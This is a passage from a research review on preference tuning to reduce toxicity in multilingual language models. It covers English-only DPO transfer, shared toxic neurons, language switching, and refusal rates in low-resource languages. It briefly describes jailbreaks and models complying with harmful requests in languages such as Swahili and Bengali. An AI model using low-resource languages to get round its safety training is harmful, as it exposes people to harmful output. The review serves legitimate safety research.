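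One study compares the methods inside the network, though on problem-solving instead of toxicity. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on newly sampled responses made internal connections more active and their use more varied than supervised fine-tuning did. DPO reduced the model's dependence on a few very strong connections but did not consistently produce these two changes. The paper attributes the difference to sampling, because a model that tries many solutions to a hard problem has to use parts of the network that were previously almost idle. Most models can already write a harmless continuation, so reducing toxicity may not require such exploration, and PPO and DPO may not differ in the same way there.

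## English-only training tested in other languages

The experiments on the network's internals used English training pairs and prompts. Most preference data is also in English, so a developer who wants a less toxic model in Korean or Polish has to either produce pairs in that language, usually by translation, or hope that English training carries over.

Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that the benefits of English-only training carry over to other languages. Several groups had found that safety training in English gave limited protection against malicious requests in other languages, even in Chinese, which has plenty of training data. Preference tuning on mostly English data had also made models worse at answering non-English questions. But an English reward model had worked well for summarising texts in other languages. Li and colleagues tested whether a reduction in toxicity carries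 over.

### DPO on English pairs

They applied DPO to six models, using the 24,576 English pairs that Lee and colleagues had built for GPT-2. Five were base models, and the sixth, Aya 23, had already been instruction-tuned in 23 languages. Each model then continued RTP-LX prompts in 17 languages, including English, writing 25 continuations per prompt, each 20 tokens long. Perspective API scored the continuations. The table gives averages over all 17 languages, and its last column measures diversity as the proportion of distinct words in the continuations.

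| Model | Weights trained | Toxicity probability | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% → 3.9% | 0.121 → 0.028 | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.520 → 0.487 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% → 6.3% | 0.122 → 0.033 | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.518 → 0.522 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Adapter | 49.2% → 14.5% | 0.139 → 0.054 | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.513 → 0.520 |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapter | 55.5% → 21.4% | 0.142 → 0.061 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.569 → 0.530 |
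| Llama 3 8B | Adapter | 64.2% → 20.1% | 0.184 → 0.063 | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.527 → 0.475 |
| Aya 23 8B | Adapter | 56.8% → 23.2% | 0.150 → 0.062 | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.509 → 0.428 |

Toxicity fell sharply in every model. If the 25 continuations of a prompt were independent, the figures would mean that the share of toxic continuations fell from about 2.5% to 0.16% for mGPT and from 4.0% to 0.9% for Llama 3. English alone can't account for changes of this size, because it makes up only a seventeenth of each average. The two Llama models are notable because only a small share of their pretraining data is in languages other than English.

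The published examples suggest how tuning changed the model's continuations. One prompt is a quoted threat to kill gay people, which translators put into Spanish and Chinese. Before tuning, mGPT continued the Spanish version with an insult. After tuning, it closed the quotation, attributed it to a speaker and continued in the style of a news report. The Chinese continuation became a rather incoherent statement about passing judgement on the people threatened, which is less violent but still unfriendly.

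### Model size and adapters

Toxicity probability fell to 4% and 6% in the two small models but only to between 14% and 23% in the four large ones. Model size may not explain this difference, because Li and colleagues also trained the large models differently. They updated all the weights of mGPT and the smaller BLOOM. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they left the original weights unchanged and trained adapters, small sets of added weights that amount to less than 2% of the total.

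To separate the two factors, they retrained the smaller BLOOM with an adapter, using the same settings and number of training steps. It remained more toxic than the version trained without an adapter, so adapters explain at least part of the gap. They attribute this to adapter training being able to change fewer weights.

It is unclear whether size also matters, because they didn't train all the weights of any large model. The most direct test would be to train all the weights of the larger BLOOM model and compare it with the smaller one, since both belong to the same family. Their training lengths would also need to match, because the large models could train for up to 20 passes through the data and the small ones for up to five.

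### Fluency, diversity and knowledge

Perplexity rose in all six models, by 13% to 37%. It rose most in the two fully trained models, where toxicity also fell most. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained mGPT at five learning rates. Higher rates made the model less toxic and its text less predictable.

Part of this apparent loss of quality may come from how they measured it. They used another language model, mT5-XL, to calculate how predictable each continuation was given its prompt. About 40% of RTP-LX prompts contain toxic words, and after a string of insults the most predictable continuation is often another insult. A fluent sentence that changes the tone can therefore have a higher perplexity than an abusive one. The figures don't separate this effect from a real loss.

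The diversity of continuations fell by 16% in Aya 23 and 10% in Llama 3, but rose slightly in both BLOOM models. Lower diversity alone can reduce toxicity probability but not average toxicity, so it can't explain the main result, a 57% to 77% drop in average toxicity.

The researchers also tested the larger BLOOM on three sets of multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. Tuning changed no score by more than 0.7 percentage points. On one set, MMLU, the model had scored only 27% to 29% before tuning, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its scores had little room to fall. The other two sets are more informative because the model scored as high as 50% on them.

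### Neurons shared between languages

A multilingual model uses the same weights for every language, so training in English also changes its output in Hindi. The change will reduce toxicity only if the model represents hostile Hindi and hostile English similarly. Li and colleagues looked for such similarities in mGPT.

They followed the method Lee and colleagues had used on GPT-2. They trained a linear probe on English comments and picked the 100 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. They then kept only those whose neurons had a positive average activation while mGPT continued toxic English prompts. This left 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons.

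Many of the 36 neurons promote related words in several languages. One in layer 14 promotes sexual terms in English, Spanish, French and Russian, among others. Another promotes words for propaganda, corruption and insult. The label "toxic neurons" fits some of the 36 poorly, however. The researchers could not assign a toxic theme to at least 13 of them, one of which mainly promotes single capital letters. Another neuron, which they classed as sexual content, mostly promotes words for "woman" and "girl" in about a dozen languages. The probe may have picked it because abusive comments often mention women, which would be the same kind of error that classifiers make with words for minorities.

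The researchers then changed the neurons' activations while the model was writing. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content turned harmless continuations of "I want to" into obscene ones in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons reduced average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The starting value is higher than the 0.121 in the table because mGPT always chose the most probable next token in this test.

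Before DPO, the 36 neurons were active in many languages, although the researchers had chosen them using only English text. After DPO, their activations were lower in every language. This is good evidence that mGPT uses some of the same neurons for toxic text across languages.

Li and colleagues also conclude that DPO carries over to other languages because it suppresses these neurons, but their intervention doesn't establish this. They could lower the activations of the 36 neurons as far as they liked, while DPO changed them less. The fall in toxicity to 0.032 therefore doesn't show how much of DPO's effect came from its smaller changes to those neurons. Yang and colleagues tested this in other models by setting toxic neurons to the activations they had after DPO, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

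Neither study reports that figure for mGPT, and it could be higher there. But if mGPT resembles the models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the reduction comes from small shifts across the whole network. Those shifts could also carry over between languages, since the model uses the same layers for every language. Yang and colleagues used English prompts, so their results don't show whether this happens. Setting the 36 neurons in mGPT to their tuned values and measuring toxicity in each language would show how much of the transfer depends on those neurons.

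### A second test and the problem of language switching

Neplenbroek and colleagues used the same English pairs and prompts, and largely the same settings, on four instruction-tuned models. DPO lowered all four models' toxicity in the other 16 languages.

Both studies tested Aya 23, and the results nearly match. Its expected maximum toxicity (EMT) fell from 0.559 to 0.303 in the first study and from 0.541 to 0.318 in the second, which left English out of the average. The agreement makes a chance result or a programming error unlikely, but both teams used the same prompts and classifier, so a problem with either could have affected both results.

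The second team paid more attention to whether the models still wrote well in other languages. They took 1,000 short, harmless sentences per language from Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences and their translations, and had each model continue them for up to 100 tokens. An automatic detector checked whether the whole continuation was in the language of the prompt. Before the extra training, 72% of continuations from Aya 23 passed this check, compared with 75% from Aya Expanse, 81% from Llama 3.1 and 83% from Gemma 2.

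After DPO, Llama 3.1 responded in the prompt's language less often. In one example, it responded to a toxic German prompt with harmless text that was not in German. This improves the toxicity score, but a user who wanted German would not consider it a success.

Such switching can distort the scores even if researchers leave out completions in the wrong language, because fewer completions then remain for each prompt, which by itself tends to lower EMT. For Llama 3.1, EMT fell by 37% when the researchers counted only completions in the right language and by 33% when they counted all of them. The similar results suggest that the distortion is small but don't prove it, because switching can also lower the second score by replacing German completions with harmless English ones.

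The Aya models provide better evidence. Their toxicity fell by about 40% after DPO even though they didn't switch languages more often, so switching can't explain all of the reduction. But the language test used harmless sentences, and the models might behave differently after hostile ones.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the Aya models lost fluency on the harmless sentences. This loss is harder to dismiss than the rise in perplexity after toxic prompts, because a polite continuation of a harmless sentence is also the expected one. Gemma 2, whose toxicity fell least, had neither problem to the same degree. This result and the learning-rate test on mGPT suggest that the damage depends partly on how much training changes a model.

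Diversity in Aya 23 fell in the first study and rose in the second, probably because the teams measured different things. The first team counted all distinct words in continuations of toxic prompts. The second counted only words that hadn't already appeared in a harmless prompt, so a model could raise its score by repeating the prompt less.

The examples from Gemma 2 show how a model can become less toxic without changing language. The original model repeated an Italian threat against Jews. After DPO, it began an Italian news item about antisemitic threats. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on polite news-site comments translated the threat into English and softened the wording only slightly.

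### Which languages gained most

In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages, including Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues tried to predict these differences from how closely a model's representation of each language matches its representation of English.

They took 200 toxic prompts that exist in every language. For each prompt in Korean, for example, they searched the 200 English prompts for the one with the most similar vector inside the model. The search succeeded if that prompt was the translation. They averaged the success rate over all layers and compared it with the percentage fall in EMT.

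The correlation between retrieval accuracy and toxicity reduction across languages was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the smaller and larger BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. Retrieval accuracy accounts for between about a third and three fifths of the variation between languages. Much of this relationship may reflect a single broad difference between the European languages closest to English and the rest. The four languages with the smallest reductions in mGPT also had the least pretraining data of the 17, which could explain both their poor match with English and their smaller reductions.

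Neplenbroek and colleagues tested several predictors of how much toxicity fell in each language, including the language's similarity to English inside the model and its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They used the Common Crawl share as a stand-in for the language's share of the training data, which they didn't know for most of the models. In the table, a negative correlation means that toxicity fell more in languages with a higher value of the predictor.

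| Model | Similarity to English inside the model | Share of web data |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.08 | −0.44 |

A language's similarity to English predicted the gains well only in the base version of Gemma, and in Aya Expanse the correlation had the opposite sign. A language's web share was a better predictor, but its correlations with the gains were weak to moderate in the Gemma and Llama models and close to zero in the Aya models.

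The failure to replicate the first predictor is not conclusive, because the second team measured similarity differently. They calculated how close each sentence's vector was to that of its English translation. If a model gives all sentences fairly similar vectors, this score can be high even when the translation is no closer than an unrelated sentence. The retrieval test avoids this problem because the correct translation has to be closer than 199 alternatives.

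The evidence for web data isn't strong either. The researchers describe the correlations outside the Aya models as statistically significant, but with 16 languages, a correlation at least as strong as −0.40 would arise by chance about one time in eight. Their calculation probably used more than one observation per language. Observations from the same language aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number from different languages would.

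The Aya models may show no pattern because their developers deliberately trained them in 23 languages, including every language in the toxicity test except Swedish. With reasonable coverage of nearly every test language, small differences in web data may no longer matter much. The languages' shares of Aya's own instruction data didn't predict the gains either.

The studies disagree most clearly about Dutch. It belongs to the group of languages that gained most in mGPT, but Neplenbroek and colleagues single it out for its small gain. They suggest that the models had seen too little Dutch, but this doesn't fit well with their results for Swedish. They list Swedish among the languages with good transfer, even though two of the four models in their average are Aya models, whose developers deliberately included Dutch but not Swedish.

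The classifier may also affect these rankings. Perspective misses some Hindi abuse, so its scores may not show all of the improvement in Hindi. It also tends to score German higher than equivalent English, which leaves German scores more room to fall.

The most consistent finding is that English-only training reduced toxicity in other languages. Both studies also suggest that toxicity tends to fall less in languages a model has learned poorly, but neither predictor is reliable enough to replace testing each language.

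### Supervised fine-tuning in one language

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that SFT on clean English text raised toxicity in all four of their models, so they concluded that only DPO was effective against it. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried SFT in seven languages and got more varied results.

They used a collection of toxic sentences with neutral rewrites. In each training language, they fine-tuned four models on 300 of the rewrites alone, so the models again had only good examples. The models then completed 100 other toxic sentences per language. The next table gives average toxicity across seven test languages, as Perspective scores multiplied by 100. The paper labels test languages inconsistently, so these averages are safer to use than its results for particular language pairs.

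| Model | Before | Trained in English | Trained in Spanish | Trained in German | Trained in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 23.3 | 26.2 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 33.4 |
| Aya 23 8B | 23.0 | 23.3 | 11.8 | 18.3 | 33.0 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 19.9 | 20.3 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| mT5-Large | 26.3 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.4 |

SFT in English left toxicity the same or slightly higher in three of the four models. This agrees with the earlier result, and both studies include the two Aya models. (The paper's text credits English training with an improvement of 2.34 points in Aya 23. That figure appears in the table for Aya Expanse, which covers the toxic originals of the training sentences, and there it belongs to Arabic training. English training raised toxicity by 1.97 points in that table and by 0.80 points in the one for Aya 23.)

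Spanish and German training, by contrast, lowered average toxicity in all four models. Spanish training roughly halved it in both Aya models. This appears to contradict the claim that only DPO works.

At least in the Aya models, Spanish training also raised average perplexity on the test sentences, from about 36 to 115 in Aya Expanse and from 28 to 56 in Aya 23. The lower toxicity may therefore come partly from worse text. German training didn't raise average perplexity in these two models, which makes its result more convincing. The study measured only toxicity and perplexity, neither of which would directly show whether training on Spanish sentences made a model answer Hindi prompts in Spanish.

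The mT5 results are probably weak evidence that the model learned to avoid toxic language from its fine-tuning texts, because average toxicity fell by about 16 points whichever language the researchers used for fine-tuning. Google pretrained mT5 to fill gaps in texts, not to continue them, so any fine-tuning on complete sentences may change its output drastically.

SFT in English also raised average toxicity on neutral prompts, from 10.5 to 21.0 in Aya Expanse, from 12.4 to 19.0 in Aya 23 and from 10.4 to 17.1 in BLOOM. The researchers suspect that the models learned a link between toxic and neutral versions of a sentence. Another possibility is that neutral rewrites of insults keep much of the original subject and style, so training on them moves a model towards the kind of text in which insults are common. Spanish training caused little or no increase on the same prompts.

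Beniwal and colleagues explain the differences between training languages by their scripts and their shares of the pretraining data. English doesn't fit this explanation, since it uses the same Latin script as Spanish and German and usually has the largest share of the data. The training sentences are a more likely cause. Researchers built the collection language by language, so the Spanish rewrites may be calmer than the English ones. Translating one set of 300 neutral sentences into every training language would test this.

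The study shows that SFT on good examples can sometimes lower toxicity scores across languages. It doesn't include DPO, so it can't show whether SFT in Spanish would match DPO on Spanish pairs. For training in English, the evidence still favours DPO.

### Languages and insults outside the tests

Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, call the transfer of safety between languages unreliable. The DPO results alone would not support such a negative conclusion, but the survey also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It treats jailbreaks and toxic continuations as two views of one problem, and much of its evidence of failure concerns malicious requests in languages with little training data. On preference tuning, it cites both DPO studies and concludes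 that transfer is possible but varies with the language.

The more pessimistic conclusion may well be right for languages that neither DPO study could test. Both studies relied on Perspective, which supports only languages with moderate or large amounts of data. If transfer is weaker in languages a model knows poorly, the studies' averages overstate transfer to the many languages Perspective doesn't cover.

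The tests also provide little evidence about insults that have no English counterpart. Most RTP-LX prompts are translated from English, and Li and colleagues didn't separately analyse the dataset's few culturally specific ones. Training on English pairs full of swear words can teach a model to avoid the equivalent words in Spanish, but those pairs contain no examples of contempt expressed through the wrong level of politeness in Korean. An average over translated prompts can't show whether the model has learned to avoid that too.

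## Toxicity by language, and training in many languages

The studies of English-only training measured how much toxicity fell in each language. Users care more about how toxic a released model is in their own language, and developers need to know whether training in that language would help.

### Toxicity levels in released models

Jain and colleagues tested six multilingual models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo; Aya-101, which the research lab Cohere For AI instruction-tuned in 101 languages; and four sizes of BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. They sorted the prompt languages into three groups by how much data exists in each language. The table gives average toxicity for four of the models, with toxicity probability in brackets.

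| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 (26.4%) | 0.207 (28.7%) | 0.216 (27.1%) |
| Aya-101 | 0.179 (34.0%) | 0.203 (35.0%) | 0.212 (39.4%) |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 0.182 (34.2%) | 0.169 (28.9%) | 0.222 (41.6%) |
| BLOOMZ 560M | 0.142 (27.2%) | 0.157 (23.9%) | 0.163 (31.1%) |

Average toxicity in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Aya-101 rises steadily from the high- to the low-resource group, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's toxicity probability peaks in the middle group. The three larger BLOOMZ models have their lowest average toxicity in the middle group.

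The differences are also small. The effect size between the high- and low-resource groups is about 0.09 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.17 for Aya-101, compared with 0.40 between base and instruction-tuned models in the same study.

The low-resource languages in Jain and colleagues' dataset are at level 3 on a common scale of language resources that runs from 0 to 5. None of the dataset's 17 languages is below level 3, so the results don't cover languages with very little digital text.

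Among individual languages, the models were least toxic in Russian and Dutch, and highly toxic in Hindi and Czech. Jain and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data includes too little Hindi and their safety training includes none. But Perspective's scores are hard to compare between languages. In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) scored simple toxic sentences that are easy to translate, and still found large differences between languages. Nogara and colleagues found a gap of 0.085 between the scores of German text and its English translation, which is larger than the rise in toxicity from high- to low-resource languages in GPT-3.5-Turbo or Aya-101.

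The table also includes no base models, so it can't show whether tuning works less well in low-resource languages or whether the models were more toxic in those languages before tuning. All six models date from 2022 to early 2024, so the toxicity levels may not apply to current models.

### Why refusals seem to transfer less well

The differences between languages are much larger in tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave three tuned models the same 100 requests in six languages. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model failed to answer safely.

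| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 0% | 13% |
| Chinese | 22% | 9% | 9% |
| Arabic | 15% | 4% | 20% |
| Korean | 50% | 14% | 21% |
| Bengali | 55% | 24% | 69% |
| Swahili | 57% | 26% | 98% |

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes the same pattern. It cites Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), who found that GPT-4 complied with 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages but fewer than 15% in high-resource ones. Yong and Bach also worked on the DPO study in which English training reduced toxicity in many other languages.

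The contrast may arise because refusing is a harder task. To refuse a request in Swahili, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then write a refusal, whereas continuing a text less toxically only requires making certain words and ideas less likely, and most continuations are harmless anyway. If the same weights promote insults in several languages, a change learned in English can make insults rarer in all of them, even if the model understands the prompt poorly. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tests it directly.

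The research that Lemofouet and colleagues review also suggests that poor understanding is the problem. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly helps in languages that are well represented in pretraining. Models also tend to split words in less common scripts into many fragments, which makes the words' meaning harder to represent. However, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that refusals in different languages share a direction inside the network. A model may therefore have a common mechanism for refusing but fail to activate it when it doesn't recognise a request as harmful.

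Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measure the two behaviours. The worst refusal failures are in languages such as Bengali and Swahili, which the toxicity studies could not test.

The toxicity studies also report how much a score changed, while the refusal studies report the level after tuning. A model that fails to refuse 57% of harmful requests in Swahili is unsafe, but without safety training the figure might have been 90%. In that case, some of the safety training would have carried over to Swahili.

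Studies also score incoherent answers differently, so a model's lack of fluency in a language can make it look less safe in one study and safer in another. In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues count an answer as safe only if it is a meaningful refusal, so a confused reply in Swahili counts as a failure. *Aya Model* (2024), which introduced Aya-101, counts an answer as harmful only if it is on topic and useful for the harmful purpose. Using that standard, GPT-4 judged fewer answers from Aya without safety training to be harmful in Zulu (65%) and Scottish Gaelic (71%) than in languages in which it was more fluent.

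### More refusals without less toxicity

The Aya team then trained the model to refuse harmful requests in many languages. They gave an early version of Aya a safety instruction before each harmful request, which led it to refuse. They then fine-tuned Aya on the same requests and refusals but left out the instruction, so that the model would learn to refuse without it. The training set had 1,360 requests per language, many of them machine-translated, and made up 3% of the fine-tuning mixture.

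Human raters judged Aya's answers to 120 new requests in each of English, Arabic and Hindi. They rated 89–90% of the answers harmful without the safety training and 4–11% with it. GPT-4's ratings showed large reductions in other languages too, including Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. Averaged over languages, 5% of the trained model's answers were harmful, compared with 12% for the early version prompted with the instruction.

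Safety training hardly changed Aya's toxicity on harmless prompts. The researchers translated such prompts from Gehman and colleagues' dataset and sampled 25 continuations for each prompt in 14 languages. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) was 0.22 for the original Aya and 0.24 for the version with safety training. Both had a toxicity probability of 8%.

The two results show that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in several languages without its continuations becoming less toxic. Refusal training might still reduce toxicity, since the test used only harmless prompts, which left little room for improvement. On English prompts about ethnic, religious and gender groups, the safety-trained version was clearly less likely to write something toxic.

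The safety instruction could be counterproductive. In preliminary tests, the team placed an instruction listing kinds of harmful content before open-ended prompts. The model then wrote more about violence and crime, and became about 19% more likely to produce toxic text about racial and gender groups.

All the tested models had much higher toxicity probabilities in German and Portuguese than in the other languages, perhaps because Perspective uses a separate network for those two.

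The safety training lowered scores on general tasks by 0.2 to 3.2 points, and raters found the refusals repetitive and overly apologetic. When they compared answers to ordinary questions, they preferred the original model in 36% of cases and the safer one in 28%, with the rest tied.

Aya's safety training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good examples only, but those examples were responses to the same kind of request that the team later tested.

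### Translated examples

Few languages have large collections of labelled toxic text, so developers often translate English ones. Pozzobon and colleagues tested whether this works in nine languages: English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. They didn't tune the model itself, the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT. They steered its choice of words with two sources of advice, one built from toxic comments and one from harmless comments. The score of each possible next token becomes

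z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z is the model's own score, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the harmless and toxic sources, and α, set to 2, controls the strength of the steering. In a method called DExperts, the sources are two fine-tuned language models. In Goodtriever, they are two searchable collections of text.

The researchers first compared translated comments with comments written in each language, using the six languages with the most data. The figures show how far EMT fell from mGPT's original level.

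| Method | Comments written in each language | Translated comments |
|---|---|---|
| Goodtriever | 38% | 44% |
| DExperts | 28% | 32% |

Translated text worked slightly better than text originally written in each language, although there was less translated text. This surprised the researchers, because translation tends to weaken insults. When they translated 1,000 toxic English comments, Perspective's toxicity scores fell in every language except Portuguese.

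Pozzobon and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that much of Perspective's training data was translated from English. Translated comments would then teach a model to avoid exactly the kind of text that the classifier recognises. The test prompts were also translated from English templates. The advantage may therefore disappear with human raters or with prompts written by native speakers.

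In Arabic, Hindi and Korean, for which the researchers had only translated comments, Goodtriever lowered EMT by 31% and DExperts lowered it by 13%. The reduction from DExperts rose to 43% when each language had a different set of translated comments instead of the same set. DExperts uses fine-tuned models, which can apply what they learn in one language to another, so a wider range of comments helps them in every language. Goodtriever looks up similar text and can't share information between languages in this way, and it worked better when every language had the same comments.

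A developer who translates preference pairs for DPO might also benefit from choosing different pairs for each language. However, DPO changes the model itself, so the result for DExperts may not apply.

### Harm that depends on local knowledge

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of eight languages write about 900 harmful prompts per language, to cover harm that translated prompts miss. The speakers labelled the harm as global if it is recognisable almost anywhere, or local if recognising it takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. About a third of the 7,419 prompts are local. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao should not be educated. A reader may miss the full force of the question without knowing that the Badjao are an indigenous group long excluded from schooling in the Philippines.

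The researchers trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. A language model produced more prompts by rephrasing 100 of the prompts in each language. Two models answered them, and GPT-4 picked the better answer in each pair. These pairs made up 15% of the training data, and general-purpose pairs made up the rest.

SFT on the preferred answers reduced harmful responses by 56.6%, as judged by GPT-4. Adding DPO after SFT gave almost the same reduction, 54.7%, but GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to general questions over the original model's 71% of the time, compared with 67.4% after SFT alone. DPO without SFT was worse on both measures. SFT therefore accounts for the whole safety gain in this experiment. As with Aya, the SFT examples were direct answers to harmful prompts.

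The researchers also varied which kind of harm the safety examples covered. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses. The original model's rates were about 26% for local harm and 36% for global harm.

| Safety examples | Local harm: SFT | Local harm: SFT, then DPO | Global harm: SFT | Global harm: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
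| Both | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

Training on examples of either kind of harm, global or local, also reduced the other kind, so a developer who has only global examples can still expect some protection against local harm. With DPO, training on local examples alone reduced both kinds the most. This advantage needs confirmation, because the differences after SFT alone are small and it is unclear why adding global examples made the result worse.

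The reductions varied widely between languages. After SFT and DPO, harmful responses fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French, where local harm increased. Aakanksha and colleagues could not explain the increase, but it may partly reflect GPT-4's judgements, which they suspect are less reliable on culturally sensitive examples.

Human raters found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did:

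| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| SFT | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| DPO only | 22.3% | 38.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 82% of the SFT model's responses, which the researchers consider high. But because both judged most responses harmless, they would have agreed on about 69% by chance. The human raters still confirmed that training helped, and they ranked the models in the same order as GPT-4 did. Their ratings matter because GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training.

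These ratings cover harm in general, including advice on self-harm, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from less toxic language.

### Using English as the target

Translated preference pairs are often clumsy or inaccurate, especially in languages with little data. Zhao and colleagues tried to make training less dependent on such pairs by using the model's own behaviour in English as a guide. Their method, MPO, starts from the reward gap, which measures how much more probable the model finds a safe answer than an unsafe one:

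RG = (1/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x)

Here y_w is the safe answer, y_l the unsafe one, and |y| the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length is necessary because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. In Llama 3.1, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.36 in Chinese and 0.05 in Swahili. Languages with smaller gaps generally had more unsafe answers.

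For each translated pair, MPO trains the model to bring the gap in the target language close to the gap for the English original:

L = E[ ( β · RG_target − RG_English )² ]

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representation of English prompts close to what it was before training.

The researchers used 700 pairs, 100 in English and 100 in each of six target languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They also trained other copies of the same models on these pairs with existing methods. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests. The averages cover all of these languages except Japanese.

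| Training | Llama 3.1, average | Llama 3.1, Swahili | Gemma 2, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 37.8% | 11.0% |
| SFT | 22.3% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| DPO | 14.7% | 37.1% | 10.6% |
| IPO | 19.1% | 38.7% | 11.1% |
| KTO | 18.6% | 42.9% | 10.4% |
| SimPO | 23.0% | 42.2% | 11.3% |
| ORPO | 11.5% | 21.3% | 8.8% |
| MPO | 6.0% | 10.8% | 6.8% |

MPO had the lowest averages for both models. In Llama, DPO lowered the rate of unsafe answers to Chinese requests from 20.3% to 3.2% but barely changed the rate in Swahili. DPO did help in Swahili on another set of requests, lowering the rate from 48.6% to 18.2%, while MPO lowered it to 5.4%.

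Jain and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between preference-tuning algorithms, but here the choice of loss function clearly affected how often Llama gave unsafe answers. The differences were much smaller in Gemma. Refusal is also a different behaviour from toxicity, and with so few training pairs, settings such as the learning rate could affect the ranking of the loss functions.

MPO depends on a language in which the model already clearly distinguishes safe from unsafe answers. When Zhao and colleagues used Bengali instead of English as the guide for Llama, unsafe answers rose to 58.2%, because the model learned to copy Bengali's near-zero gap between safe and unsafe answers. With Arabic as the guide, the rate was 17.0%.

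The method had little effect on Llama's general abilities. In the six target languages, its average score rose from 40.1% to 44.7% on mathematics problems and fell from 45.4% to 44.7% on a test of general knowledge.

The same idea could in principle apply to toxicity, with clean and toxic continuations replacing safe and unsafe answers. Researchers would first need a model with a large gap in English, which DPO on English pairs might provide.

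### Newer methods and the risk to dialects

Lemofouet and colleagues describe several newer ways to train models with little data. Paul and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to translate preference data into Hindi, filtered out poor translations, and trained with SFT followed by DPO. They found that 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Bu and colleagues (2026) added a loss that makes a model's internal representations more consistent across languages, so they didn't need example answers in every language. Lim and colleagues (2025) reported that toxicity in Singlish, an English-based language of Singapore, fell by 99% after SFT and KTO.

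Research on moderation tools gives another reason for caution about translated data. Tan and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for Singapore and found that simply adding translated training examples made it less accurate. They were testing for local forms of abuse, which translations from English are unlikely to contain. Pozzobon and colleagues found that translated data helped with steering, but they judged the results with Perspective, which may favour translated text.

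Dan and colleagues warn that training can also remove language that should be kept. Communities sometimes reclaim slurs as friendly terms, and a word can be offensive in one dialect and ordinary in another. If English-speaking raters or an English-centred classifier supply the feedback, preference tuning may teach a model to avoid such words altogether. Dan and colleagues expect a model's writing to become more generic, more formal or closer to English in languages it knows poorly.

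The evidence for these warnings is mostly indirect. Dan and colleagues support their claim about the loss of identity-related language with studies of English models, which mainly examined filtering and steering rather than preference tuning. For example, Welbl and colleagues found that filtering training data made a model worse at predicting African-American English. A similar test could compare how well a multilingual model predicts harmless text in several dialects before and after DPO.

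### Languages without a toxicity classifier

Perspective supports 18 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Jain and colleagues left out languages with less data because they had no tool to score toxicity in them. The experiments in Bengali, Swahili and Zulu measured whether answers to harmful requests were safe, not how models continue a text, so they can't show how English DPO affects a model's toxicity in Swahili, if at all.

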